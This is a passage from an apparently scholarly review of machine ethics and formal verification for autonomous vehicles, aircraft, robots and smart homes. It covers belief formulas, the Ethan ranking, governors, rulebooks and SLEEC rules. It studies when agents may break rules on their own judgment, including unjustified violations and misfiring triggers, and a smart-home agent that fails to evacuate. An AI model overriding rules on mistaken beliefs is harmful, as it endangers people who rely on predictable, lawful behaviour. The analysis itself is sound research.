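| The limit is 50, and the passenger is late | To break the rule for a bad reason | The agent's plans |

A formula about beliefs can separate the car with the late passenger from the other three:

□(B over_limit → B only_way_to_avoid_collision)

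The car that misread the limit satisfies this formula because it doesn't believe it is speeding. Both cars that believe a collision is coming also satisfy it. The car with the late passenger violates it, so a model checker would identify the plan responsible. The formula doesn't distinguish a real collision risk from an imaginary one. Doing so requires separate evidence about the sensors.

Prakken is less convinced that an autonomous vehicle needs to justify its decisions. He argues that the main task is to produce lawful behaviour, and that a log of the system's internal actions may be enough for a court if something goes wrong. A driver's state of mind also matters little under Dutch traffic law. Liability depends largely on whether the driver broke a rule and, in some cases, whether harm followed.

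That may be enough to assign liability after an accident, but a certifier has to predict what the vehicle will do next. The car that misread a sign will speed again wherever it misreads one. A better camera may fix that, but it won't help the car that speeds for late passengers. A good record can also mislead, since a car that stops at a red light only because it mistook a shadow for a pedestrian will drive through the next red light. Fisher and colleagues report that no existing standard assesses a system's intentions and goals.

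Investigators need a system's reasons in a form they can use. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) presents a model for autonomous vehicles that first detects a legal violation and then evaluates it, allowing for some exceptions. Connecting this legal reasoning to the vehicle's planning remains future work. Until then, the evaluation can show afterwards that a violation was excusable, but it can't help the vehicle decide whether to commit one.

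### Judgement in every rule

One objection to the distinction is that nobody can apply a rule without judgement. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the problem with a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it may or may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial. Hart called this feature of language *open texture*. He held that general rules have a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of doubtful cases, in which judges must use discretion. If every rule has a penumbra, the rules layer will also have to make value judgements.

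Hart's account limits the objection, because rules do have a core of clear cases. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) recalls his warning that lawyers should study the penumbra without becoming preoccupied with it. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out that precedents also settle many doubtful cases, so once a court has ruled on bicycles, the next cyclist has an answer. Traffic law has an advantage because road users need clear rules to coordinate. Prakken finds only three genuinely open norms in the Dutch traffic laws, although he also lists several vague terms in the detailed regulations.

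Open texture also differs from justified violation. With the toy car, the doubt is about what the rule covers. An ambulance driving to an injured jogger is certainly a vehicle, so the doubt is about whether to enforce the rule. An agent can be unsure whether a rule applies without having any reason to disobey it.

In practice, rule-following and ethical choice are harder to separate, because judges often consult a rule's purpose to decide what it covers. *Closing the Loop* (2026) accepts that an open-textured question may have no uniquely correct formalisation, but argues that people can still formalise a rule after interpreting it, even if moral and political theories guided the interpretation. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) similarly claims that its method helps experts and software work through open texture together, not that it eliminates it. On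 this approach, people make the value judgement before certification, when they agree on the formula. The agent that applies the formula on the road is following a rule, and a certifier can check whether it does so.

### Ethics in every decision

Some designers also reject the separation because they treat every decision as an ethical one. Dennis's slides, *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, call such systems *global* and contrast them with *constraint-based* systems, in which a separate component guides or limits the rest. The global view has some merit, because a car that passes a school at exactly the speed limit exposes children to more danger than one that slows down, and a component that runs only in emergencies would never account for the difference.

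But a decision can have ethical consequences without the vehicle reasoning about ethics each time. Prakken cites the legal theorist Neil MacCormick for the view that reasoning from first principles is undesirable in traffic. If every car worked out afresh who most deserved to go first at a junction, other drivers couldn't predict what it would do. Following the rule is usually the ethical choice because everyone else relies on it. Designers can add a rule to slow down at the school, and a model checker can verify that the vehicle follows it.

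Alves and colleagues designed an autonomous car in which one agent drives and a separate ethical agent monitors both the surroundings and the driving agent and sends recommendations. A human driver can take over. The ethical agent compares plans using fixed values: 10 for keeping road users safe, 10 for keeping the passengers safe, 9 for obeying traffic rules, −1 for minor damage to the car and −2 for minor damage to something nearby.

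In one of their examples, the car has a green light and a pedestrian is hurrying across the junction. Braking has a value of 10 because it protects the pedestrian, and driving on has a value of 9 because, according to the researchers, it respects the traffic rule. The ethical agent recommends braking. This is the right recommendation, but it is a poor example of ethics overriding law. Under the UK Highway Code, drivers at a junction should give way to pedestrians who have started to cross, and the same researchers had formalised this rule in earlier work. The car could have reached the right answer by following the rules. When a set of rules is incomplete, ordinary compliance can look like an ethical exception.

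In the other example, a second car is close behind. Both plans now have a value of 10, so the ethical agent warns the human and starts to hand over control. The researchers base the handover on the German ethics commission's guideline that nobody can program an ethically unquestionable answer to a genuine dilemma. The guideline is reasonable, but the handover is little use to a pedestrian already in front of the car, because the human needs time to understand the situation before taking control.

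The design would also need careful verification, and the researchers had not yet implemented it. They propose checking whether a recommendation always leads to the road user being safe. A proof about the ethical agent alone could not establish this, because the driving agent may reject the recommendation or ask for a different one. A developer would have to verify the two agents together, including every reason the driving agent might refuse.

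### A licence to break rules

The safety of a separate ethical component depends on what triggers it. If it may override a rule whenever obeying would cause some harm, it will override rules constantly, since even waiting at a red light harms anyone in a hurry. A trigger reserved for emergencies can still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose breaking a rule is necessary in one decision out of 100,000, and the trigger detects 99% of these cases but fires by mistake in one out of every 1,000 others. Over 100,000 decisions, it will fire correctly about once and wrongly about 100 times, so about 99% of the violations will be unjustified.

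A developer can narrow the trigger by requiring the agent to satisfy a formula such as:

□(B breaking_rule → B serious_harm_otherwise ∧ B no_lawful_alternative)

In words, whenever the agent believes it is breaking a rule, it also believes that serious harm would otherwise follow and that no lawful option would prevent that harm. The last condition should require the agent to believe that there is no lawful alternative. If it required only that the agent not believe there is one (¬B lawful_alternative), an agent that never looked for one would pass. A further condition could limit how far the agent departs from the rule, as American aviation law does for pilots.

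Even the narrower formula doesn't prevent misfires, because an agent that wrongly believes there is an emergency still satisfies it. The developer has to measure how often the agent makes this mistake, and the example shows that the error rate must be far below one in a thousand.

Making the trigger very hard to fire also causes problems. A car that never leaves its lane may wait behind a broken-down vehicle indefinitely. Slowing down when in doubt is not always lawful either. Prakken recounts that, for safety, Google had capped its test cars at 25 mph on roads with a 35 mph limit, and that Californian police stopped one for holding up a long queue at 24 mph. He thinks the same driving would break Article 5 in the Netherlands.

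Regulators could set the trigger cautiously at first and adjust it as evidence comes in. American pilots must already report emergency deviations on request. If autonomous vehicles had to report every deliberate violation and the beliefs that led to it, regulators could compare those beliefs with what happened and count how often the trigger fired wrongly. They would also need reports of serious harm that occurred while a vehicle was following the rules, because when the trigger fails to fire, there is no violation to report.

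## Choosing the least unethical plan and proving the choice

An agent that may break rules needs a way to choose when every option breaks one. Dennis, Fisher, Slavkovik and Webster designed such a method for unmanned aircraft. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues) describes a 2013 prototype called Ethan, which adds an ethical policy to the Gwendolen agent language. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) present a framework for choosing plans in this way and claim to show that the agent picks the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

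### Principles, contexts and ranks

An Ethan agent starts with ordinary plans, which the researchers assume are ethical and obey the Rules of the Air. It consults its ethical policy only if no plan applies or if the plans it has tried aren't working. It then does the following:

1. The agent sends a separate planner its goal and a list of the ethical principles that matter in the current situation.
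2. The planner returns new plans and lists the principles that each one might violate.
3. The agent compares these lists using its ethical policy and tries the best plan.
4. If that plan fails, the agent crosses it off and tries the best of the remaining plans.

The agent doesn't send the planner its ranking of the principles, because the researchers wanted an aircraft to be able to keep its policy private. This also keeps the comparison inside the agent, where a model checker can examine it. The prototype had no real planner, so the researchers wrote the new plans for each scenario by hand.

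The researchers give four general principles as examples, ordered from the most serious to violate to the least: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. An agent can't apply these directly, because the same movement can be harmful in one situation and harmless in another. Moving ten metres to the left might injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground, but not when it is in the air.

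The policy consists of entries E(c, φ, i), where c is a context, φ is an outcome that violates a principle in that context, and i is the violation's rank, with higher ranks being worse. In the prototype, each context is a phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, and the aircraft is always in exactly one phase.

To compare two plans, the agent starts at the highest rank and counts the principles each plan might violate there. The plan with fewer violations is more ethical. If the numbers are equal, the agent moves down a rank and counts again. If they are equal at every rank, the plans are equally ethical. In symbols, let nᵢ(p) be the number of principles of rank i that plan p might violate. Then p is more ethical than q if, for some rank i,

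nᵢ(p) < nᵢ(q), and nₖ(p) = nₖ(q) for every rank k above i.

The definition printed in the prototype paper needs two corrections to give this ordering. One condition can never be true, because it compares a plan's violations with each other instead of with the other plan's. This error is harmless, because the other condition covers the same cases. However, that second condition requires "exactly one" matching violation at each higher rank, which fails when principles share a rank. Suppose plan A violates two principles of rank 4, while plan B violates one of rank 4 and one of rank 3. Read literally, the definition makes each plan more ethical than the other. Pairing off the violations one by one instead makes B more ethical, which is surely what the researchers meant.

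### Landing with little fuel

In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner offers three sites:

| Landing site | Principles the landing might violate (rank) |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4); do not hit objects on the ground (3); do not fly below 500 feet (2); do not damage own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | Do not hit people (5); do not fly below 500 feet (2) |
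| Empty public road | Do not damage critical infrastructure (4); do not fly below 500 feet (2) |

At rank 5, only the field with people has a violation, so the agent rejects it. At rank 4, the power-line field and the road have one violation each. At rank 3, the power-line field has one and the road has none, so the agent lands on the road. The agent would also choose the power-line field over the field with people, although the power-line field puts twice as many principles at risk.

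Landing in the power-line field risks the same violations as landing on the road, plus two more, so the road is better under any ranking. The agent needs the policy's ranking only to decide that hitting people is worse than damaging infrastructure, which few people would dispute.

The choice depends much more on the planner's lists. Suppose the planner added "do not hit people" to the road's list because a car might come round a bend. The road and the field with people would then both have a violation of rank 5, so the agent would land among the power lines, even though the ethical policy had not changed.

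### Brake failure and an erratic intruder

In another scenario, the unmanned aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off, while a manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. The agent turns left, which risks damaging the unmanned aircraft (rank 1) and the runway lights (rank 2). Turning right would risk damaging the unmanned aircraft (rank 1) and hitting a member of staff who has strayed into the area (rank 3), and continuing straight would risk hitting the manned aircraft (rank 4).

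The program printed in the paper ranks these four principles in reverse, from 4 for damaging the unmanned aircraft down to 1 for hitting the manned one. An agent with those ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is probably a printing error, because the researchers report that the agent turned left, and because the program for their intruder scenario gives worse violations higher ranks. But a developer could easily make the same mistake in a real policy, and the agent would follow that policy exactly.

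The intruder scenario includes legal rules among the principles. The unmanned aircraft meets another aircraft head-on and turns right, as the Rules of the Air require. The other aircraft keeps coming towards it, perhaps because its pilot is badly trained or malicious. The agent's only ordinary plan has failed, so it asks the planner for more. Its policy for this phase of flight contains four principles:

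- φ1: obey the rule to turn right (rank 2);
- φ2: stay above 500 feet (rank 2);
- φ3: do not hit objects on the ground (rank 3);
- φ4: do not hit another aircraft (rank 4).

The planner suggests turning left, which violates φ1; making an emergency landing, which might violate φ2, φ3 and φ4; and returning to base, which might violate φ4. The agent turns left first because the worst violation in that plan has only rank 2, but the intruder matches the turn. Returning to base and landing both risk a violation of rank 4, but landing also risks one of rank 3, so the agent returns to base and escapes.

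Webster and colleagues handled the head-on encounter by rewriting the rule's formula. Ethan keeps the rule unchanged and treats breaking it as one harm among others. This makes exceptions easier to add, because the developer doesn't have to foresee each one. But the agent then weighs a legal duty against other concerns, which a regulator may not want for every rule.

The ordering ranks plans only by what they might violate and doesn't account for how likely they are to work. An intruder that has followed one turn may well follow another, yet the planner doesn't list a possible collision under turning left. The agent therefore tried two manoeuvres before the one that worked, while the other aircraft was still approaching. A better planner would have listed the collision risk, so turning left would have violated ranks 4 and 2, and the agent would have returned to base immediately.

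### What the model checker proved

The researchers verified the intruder scenario with AJPF, the model checker that Webster and colleagues had used. They first gave the agent beliefs about which plans were available, which it had tried, and which principles each plan might violate. They then proved four properties:

- □(B concern(φ1) → B others_violate([φ1, φ2, φ3, φ4]))
- □(B concern(φ2) → B others_violate([φ2, φ3, φ4]))
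- □(B concern(φ3) → B others_violate([φ3, φ4]))
- □(B concern(φ4) → B others_violate([φ4]))

The belief *concern(φ)* means that the chosen plan might violate φ, and *others_violate* means that every untried plan might violate at least one principle in the list. So if the chosen plan might violate a principle, every untried plan might violate something as bad or worse. In the model, the intruder could appear or disappear at any moment, so AJPF explored every combination of plans succeeding and failing. Each check covered 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds.

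These four properties don't prove that the agent follows the whole plan ordering. Suppose a faulty agent has tried turning left and then chooses the emergency landing before returning to base. Landing risks violating φ2, φ3 and φ4, while returning to base risks violating only φ4. Landing is worse, but all four properties still hold because φ4 appears in every list. The properties compare only the plans' worst violations, so they can't distinguish between plans that tie on those. In the low-fuel scenario, similar properties would hold whether the agent chose the power-line field or the road.

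The researchers say that further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option. For the intruder scenario, one could be:

□(B selected(emergency_landing) → B already_tried(return_to_base))

An independent reviewer should write the lists in these properties from the approved policy. If a tool generated them from the ranks in the program, it would copy any mistake in those ranks into the check. With the reversed ranks for the brake failure, for example, the model checker would confirm that driving at the manned aircraft was the least unethical choice, whereas the reviewer's lists would produce a counterexample.

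Dennis and colleagues call their verification preliminary. To make the properties checkable, they added beliefs to the running program that could affect its behaviour, which they consider undesirable. They also leave open how well the method scales, and the prototype chose among only three handwritten plans. A model checker can explore every order in which those plans might fail, but it can't detect whether the planner overlooked a fourth plan that would have harmed nobody.

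### Governors

An *ethical governor* is a component that checks a system's proposed actions before the system carries them out. Ronald Arkin's governor, designed for military unmanned aircraft, prohibits any plan it judges unethical. This veto is simple, and engineers can verify it separately from the rest of the system, but it can't help when every available plan violates an ethical rule. In the low-fuel landing, it would reject all three sites even though the aircraft has to come down somewhere.

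In *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, Ghosh and Smith adapted an aircraft example from the 2016 paper, labelled each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden, and removed the forbidden ones from their model. They then used a model checker to check properties such as whether some path leads to take-off. Each check took about a tenth of a second or less, even with 40 obstacles. The method works well when a permissible path exists, but it doesn't rank the forbidden actions, so it can't select the least bad one.

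Alan Winfield and colleagues designed a governor called a *consequence engine*, which simulates each available action and compares the results. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the engine and an attempt to verify it. For each person or robot, the engine assigns a score of 0 for staying safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into a hole. If all actions are equally safe for the human, the robot may choose any action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it must choose from those that are least dangerous for the human. The robot may therefore bump into someone to stop them from falling.

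Winfield's team tested this with small robots, some of which stood in for humans and moved towards a hole. The robot with the engine could save them by getting in their way, which made them swerve. When there was only one "human", the robot saved it every time. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield then rebuilt the engine as an agent on a grid of 25 squares and checked it with AJPF. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that no human fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. They proved a weaker guarantee for each of the two humans: if the robot believes that the human is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never comes to believe that the human has fallen in.

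This is surprising, since a robot can't reach two people at once. The researchers traced the result to the layout of the grid. The robot always made the same first move, and whenever both humans approached the hole together, the hole lay between the robot and one of them. The robot therefore never had to choose between two people it could reach. If it had picked at random among equally good first moves, the property might have failed. A correct proof can depend on an incidental detail of the model, so a reviewer should be suspicious when a result looks too good.

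Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, built a governor that can propose actions as well as judge them. It has four modules:

- a simulator that predicts the result of each task the robot might perform;
- a planner that suggests more tasks if all the existing ones leave a human too close to danger;
- a BDI agent that chooses the best task;
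- a recorder that logs the data and the agent's reasoning.

The researchers used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics for their test. These laws tell a robot to protect humans, obey them and protect itself, in that order. The researchers chose them because they are simple and familiar, not because they would make a good ethical code. The agent first compares how close each task leaves the human to danger. It then compares how well the tasks follow the human's orders, and finally how close they bring the robot to danger. On each measure, it treats two tasks as equal if both are good enough.

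In one trial, a second robot played a human walking towards a dangerous object. The first robot could go to either of two objects or intercept the "human" at one of three points. Two of the interception points would keep the "human" far enough from danger, and the robot chose the one that was safer for itself. The "human" stopped when the robot came near, and the robot then continued to its own destination. In another trial, the robot delayed obeying a direct order so that it could make the same kind of rescue.

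The researchers used AJPF to check three properties, one for each law. With two tasks to choose from, each check covered 1,192 states and took less than a minute. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They then assumed the comparisons were consistent, so that if task A is better than B, and B is better than C, A is better than C. With this assumption, each check covered 1,708,076 states and took about three days. Without it, the checker quickly found a case in which the agent chose nothing, because its preferences could be circular.

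The assumption is reasonable, because the agent compares tasks by measured quantities such as distance, and Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof of it. They also consider it enough to check three tasks because the planner always adds three, but in the rescue trial the robot compared those with its original two, making five. Checking five would probably take far too long. A mathematical proof can cover this case instead, since a consistent ranking without ties always has a best option, however many options there are. Developers could prove general facts about the ordering mathematically and use the model checker to verify that the program applies it correctly.

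### What a strict ranking ignores

Ethan checks only whether a plan might violate a principle, not how likely or serious the violation is. Suppose an aircraft can land at a site where it has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person, or at one where it will certainly cut a power line that supplies a town. With the low-fuel ranks, the agent always cuts the power line, because hitting a person (rank 5) outweighs cutting the line (rank 4) at any probability. Cutting the line might also endanger people in the town, but the agent takes that into account only if the planner adds it to the list.

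A planner could ignore very small risks, but somebody would have to set the limit. If the limit were one in 100,000, the agent would treat a risk of one in 110,000 as nothing and a risk of one in 90,000 as if harm were certain. Risks below the limit also add up. A fleet that made a million landings, each with a risk just under the limit, would hit about ten people.

The severity of harm creates a similar problem. Slightly injuring one person and killing ten can both count as a single violation of "do not hit people". A developer can split the principle, for example into one for injuring and one for killing. But Ethan counts violations within each rank, so splitting a principle can change decisions in unintended ways. If a developer replaced "do not hit objects on the ground" with separate principles for buildings and vehicles at the same rank, a plan that risked hitting both would count as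 two violations instead of one.

The governor built by Bremner and colleagues partly solves this, because it measures distances and ranks all sufficiently safe tasks equally. But if no task keeps the human safe enough, a task that leaves the human a centimetre further from danger ranks higher, whatever the risk to the robot. In a real rescue, the error in the robot's position could easily be larger than a centimetre.

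### Leaving some principles unranked

Ethan also assumes that the aircraft is in only one context at a time. If it has to avoid another aircraft while landing, two policies apply, and each ranks outcomes only against others in its own context. Suppose the landing policy gives hitting people on the ground rank 2, and the avoidance policy gives hitting another aircraft rank 2. The equal ranks don't mean that the two harms are equally bad. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that the agent can't judge which plan is more ethical in such cases.

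A partial order, like the one for the collision regulations at sea, can leave such principles unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a system for self-driving cars, developed at the company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, and the priorities among the rules determine which outcomes are better. The researchers also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve its existing constraints. A regulator could therefore approve a basic rulebook and let manufacturers add to it within fixed limits.

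Lercher and colleagues extend rulebooks to several vehicles that respond to each other. They illustrate unranked rules with two robots that meet head-on in a narrow corridor. Avoiding a collision matters most, while keeping enough clearance and staying inside a marked area are not ranked against each other. A robot may squeeze past inside the area or leave it to keep its clearance, and neither choice is better than the other.

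For a partial order, a developer can prove that no available plan is better than the chosen one, but the chosen plan may not be better than the alternatives. Suppose a regulator hasn't ranked hitting people against damaging infrastructure. In the low-fuel landing, the road is better than the power-line field because it risks fewer of the same violations. But neither the road nor the field with people ranks above the other, so the proof would also hold for an aircraft that landed among the people. A partial order avoids inventing priorities that nobody has agreed on, but the regulator still has to supply the important ones.

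The method also exposes contradictions. If a regulator adds priorities that would put A above B, B above C and C above A, the resulting cycle shows exactly which priorities clash. In Ethan, a developer assigns a number to each principle, so a cycle can't occur within one context, which makes a bad ranking harder to notice.

For ships, Lercher and colleagues call an outcome legal if every vessel breaks the rules as little as possible, given what the others do. They prove that if a vessel never puts its private goals, such as saving fuel, above the legal ranking, those goals can affect only which of the legal outcomes is selected. A regulator could therefore approve the ranking without knowing every operator's commercial aims. In all their tests, they could use public information alone to identify vessels that ignored the ranking.

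The method also measures how serious a violation is. For a collision, it uses the highest relative speed of the two vessels while they are too close, so a vessel that can't avoid a collision will choose a slower collision over a faster one. But each concern still takes complete priority over those ranked below it, so a tiny reduction in collision speed would justify breaking any number of less important rules.

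### Weighing risks

Risk-weighted planning allows trade-offs between harms. The planner estimates the probability of each harm, multiplies it by a number for how bad the harm would be, and adds up the results:

risk(p) = Σ probability of harm × severity of harm

It then chooses the plan with the lowest total risk. Suppose a developer assigns a severity of 1 to cutting the power line and 1,000 to killing a person. The site with a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone has a risk of 0.001, and the site where the aircraft is certain to cut the line has a risk of 1. The aircraft chooses the first site, as most people probably would.

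With the same numbers, the aircraft would also accept a one-in-1,100 chance of killing someone to save the power line, since that risk is only about 0.91. Raising the severity of a death to a million would prevent this, but the aircraft would then rate the two original sites almost equally. With any fixed severity, the aircraft will accept some chance of death to protect property, which fits poorly with the priority that the German Road Traffic Act gives to human life. A strict ranking follows that priority more directly, but it can lead to absurd choices when the danger to life is tiny.

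Weighted sums are also harder to check. The consequence engine in Winfield's trials used one to combine progress towards the target with danger to the robot and the humans. Bremner and colleagues replaced a similar function with explicit comparisons because people found it difficult to understand and because arbitrary numbers can make a model checker's search infinite. Their agent only requires a judgement of whether one task is better than, worse than or equal to another. Lercher and colleagues add that changing a single weight can alter behaviour in ways that are hard to predict.

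A developer can still prove by ordinary mathematics that a planner picks the plan with the lowest total among those it considers. That proof is weak evidence of safety if the estimates are wrong, and estimates of very rare accidents are especially hard to test. If the planner underestimates the chance of hitting a person by a factor of ten, it effectively treats a death as one tenth as bad as it should.

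One compromise is to combine a limit on danger to people with weighted risks below it. The agent would reject every plan above the limit if it had one below, and then choose the lowest total among the plans that remained. This turns the most important comparison into a yes-or-no question that a model checker can handle:

□(B plan_over_limit → B no_plan_under_limit)

In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan exceeds the limit, it also believes that no plan stays within it. A regulator could understand this requirement and set the limit. The limit would have to apply to a plan's total danger, because a planner could otherwise split one large risk into several small ones that each pass.

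## Getting the ethical requirements right

A model checker can prove that an agent follows its ethical policy, but not that the policy is good. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe a policy of their own that looked sensible but would have kept people inside a burning house.

### The house that would not evacuate

The policy was for an agent that controls a smart home. Suppose there is a fire at night. The agent can turn on the lights, try to evacuate the residents, do both or do neither. Its developers gave it a simple model of causes and effects:

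- people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight;
- people leave the house if the agent attempts an evacuation and they can see;
- people are safe if they leave the house or there is no danger in it, and a fire is a danger.

The model also assigns each of two outcomes a *utility*, a number for how good or bad it is. Having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10. Turning on the lights and evacuating the house totals 9. Every other option totals 0 or less because nobody gets out.

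An agent that maximised the total would therefore evacuate. This agent instead applied the *principle of double effect*, a doctrine rooted in Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The agent ran on Juno, a system for reasoning with several ethical theories, which Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues introduced in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021). Under the principle, an action is permissible only if it meets five conditions. The table applies them to turning on the lights and evacuating, with a utility of 0 for anything the model doesn't include.

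| Condition | In the fire | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Neither action has a negative utility | Yes |
| No intended consequence is bad | The model lists "lights on" (−1) as intended | No |
| Some intended consequence is good | The model lists "people leave" as intended, but gives it no utility | No |
| No bad consequence is a means to a good one | "Lights on" (−1) leads to "people are safe" (+10) | No |
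| The total utility is positive | −1 + 10 = 9 | Yes |

Dennis and Fisher attribute the problem only to the condition about means. The failures in the two rows above it come from how they wrote their simplified example. A developer could easily repair them by stating that the agent turns on the lights so that people can see, and evacuates so that people are safe. Neither intended consequence would then be bad, and one would be good.

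The condition about means would still fail. Juno counts one thing as the cause of another if both happen and the effect would not have happened without the cause. If the lights were off, nobody could see to leave, so nobody would be safe. The lights being on is therefore a means to safety, and because it has a utility of −1, the principle forbids the whole plan. The agent's other three options also fail, since none has a positive total. When no action is permissible, Juno does nothing by default.

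With the two repairs, the same agent would evacuate the house in daylight, when nobody needs the lights. A developer who tested it only during the day would never have found the problem.

The people who built Juno couldn't agree on how to fix the example. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then have a utility of 0, and using electricity a utility of −1. Using electricity doesn't help anyone see, so it is a side effect, and the agent may evacuate.

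This fix gives the right answer, but it also shows how much the principle of double effect depends on how a developer describes events. The principle is supposed to forbid pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five others. But if a developer models "the trolley hits the man" as neutral and "the man dies" as a further consequence, his death becomes a side effect as well, and the principle permits the push. A reviewer therefore has to examine the causal model as closely as the utilities.

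### Why sign-off is not enough

When an agent's ethical policy is written down, its *stakeholders* (the people with an interest in how it behaves, such as its users, owners and regulators) can read it. Some researchers see this as a major benefit. If the stakeholders approve the policy as a faithful statement of their values, the system is arguably correct by construction and needs no further verification.

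Dennis and Fisher present the smart home as a counterexample. A resident would probably accept every line of the model, since lights use electricity and people need to see their way out. She might well accept the principle too. The mistake appears only when someone works out what the model and the principle imply together. Even the developers missed it, and a resident with no training in formal reasoning is less likely to notice it.

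They therefore recommend checking two kinds of property. One kind is about whether the program implements its ethical theory correctly. Checking this usually means showing that the program always chooses the least unethical option according to that theory. The proofs about Ethan and the robot that followed Asimov's laws were of this kind. The smart home would have passed, because it applied the principle of double effect exactly.

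The other kind of check establishes that the developers chose the right ethical rules. People decide what the system should do in a particular scenario, and the model checker confirms that it does so. For the smart home, the requirement is that the agent evacuates in a fire, whatever the time of day or whatever else is happening. This check would have exposed the mistake.

Dennis and Fisher also applied it to a version of Ethan's emergency landing. The policy contains Ethan's four general principles, from not harming people (the worst to violate) down to not damaging property. The aircraft has up to four places to land:

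- an empty field, which violates nothing;
- a public road, which risks damage to property;
- a field with power lines, which also risks damage to property;
- a field with people in it.

Each site may or may not be available, so there are 16 combinations. The empty field is available in eight of them, and the aircraft should choose it every time. In six others it should choose the road or the power lines. In one, only the field with people is left, and in the last there is nowhere to land. The model checker went through all the combinations and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. With D for "the agent performs the action", this requirement could be written as:

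□(D land_on_road → ¬B empty_field_available)

Writing out the expected choices can also expose gaps in a policy. In this version of the example, choosing the road violates the same single principle as choosing the power lines, so the policy doesn't favour either. If the stakeholders expect the aircraft to choose the road, they need to add a principle that distinguishes the two.

Scenario checks work because people are often surer about a specific case than about a general principle. Almost everyone agrees that people should evacuate a burning house, even if they disagree about why. The checks help much less with real dilemmas, where there is no agreed answer to test against. They can also miss errors in scenarios nobody thought to include.

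### Ethics that change with the context

The right utilities can depend on the situation. People usually want to see in the evening, for example, but not while they are asleep. Dennis and colleagues therefore let Juno update its ethical model as the context changes. Each context has a guard, such as "it is night", and a list of changes to a default model. Juno repeatedly does the following:

1. It collects new information about the house.
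2. It returns to the default model and applies the changes for every context whose guard is true.
3. It uses an ethical theory to find the permissible actions.
4. It chooses one and carries it out.

Several contexts, such as night and fire, can apply at once. The developers must ensure that two such contexts never give the same outcome different utilities, or the result could depend on which change Juno applied last.

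The researchers tried two ethical theories. The *utilitarian* agent chooses the action with the highest total utility. The *Kantian* agent follows Kant's principle that nobody may be used merely as a means. In Juno, this means that if an action affects someone on the way to its goal, the goal must also benefit that person.

The two agents can disagree about whether to turn on a games console to quiet some noisy children. If a parent wants to watch television, the utilitarian agent turns on the console, but the Kantian agent doesn't, because only the parent benefits from the goal. If the parent wants to wrap Christmas presents, both agents turn on the console, because the children will benefit from the presents.

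The Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On an evening when the children are quiet, it permits everything, so an agent that relied on it alone would be as likely to evacuate the house as to turn on the lights. The researchers used the utilitarian method to choose among the actions the principle permitted.

They then proved the same safety property for both agents:

□(B fire → ◇D evacuate)

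In words, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually attempts an evacuation. AJPF checked this for every combination and sequence of contexts. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a regulator should ask for a property with a time limit. Still, the proof shows that a regulator can require a particular result without deciding which moral theory is true. If the residents later change their settings, the developer can run the check again, and any counterexample will show the residents which situation their changes have made unsafe.

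### Settling the ethics before deployment

Instead of giving a machine an ethical theory, people can work out the answers beforehand and give it rules. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, describe how to write *SLEEC rules*, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they are meant to respect. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers, carers and users write the rules together in five stages:

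1. They choose the principles that matter for the system, such as privacy and respect for the user's autonomy.
2. They connect each principle to something the system can do, and write simple rules. For example, asking for the user's agreement can stand in for respecting her autonomy, and a robot can do this if it recognises speech.
3. They look for ways in which each rule could harm the user or violate a principle.
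4. They identify conflicts between principles and decide which matters more in that situation.
5. They add exceptions to the rule, and return to the third stage to check whether the new version causes other problems.

Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. To respect the user's autonomy, the group starts with a simple rule: when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them. But someone outside might see her undressed, so they add an exception: *unless* she is undressed, in which case the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why. When they check this version, they realise that a refusal could upset her badly, so they add another exception: *unless* she is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains.

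The finished rule puts avoiding distress above privacy, and privacy above obedience, but only for curtains. The developer of a general ethical policy would have to rank these principles for every situation, but the group doesn't. The group still has to decide what counts as "highly distressed", and the robot has to recognise it. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that a rule can account for degrees of distress, though somebody would still have to decide how much distress justifies opening the curtains.

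### How tools find mistakes in the rules

Researchers have developed a small language for SLEEC rules that is close to ordinary English. Each rule has the form "when *event* then *response*", with optional time limits and "unless" clauses. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate it with a care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. Two of its rules are:

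- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not agree, in which case do not call for four minutes.

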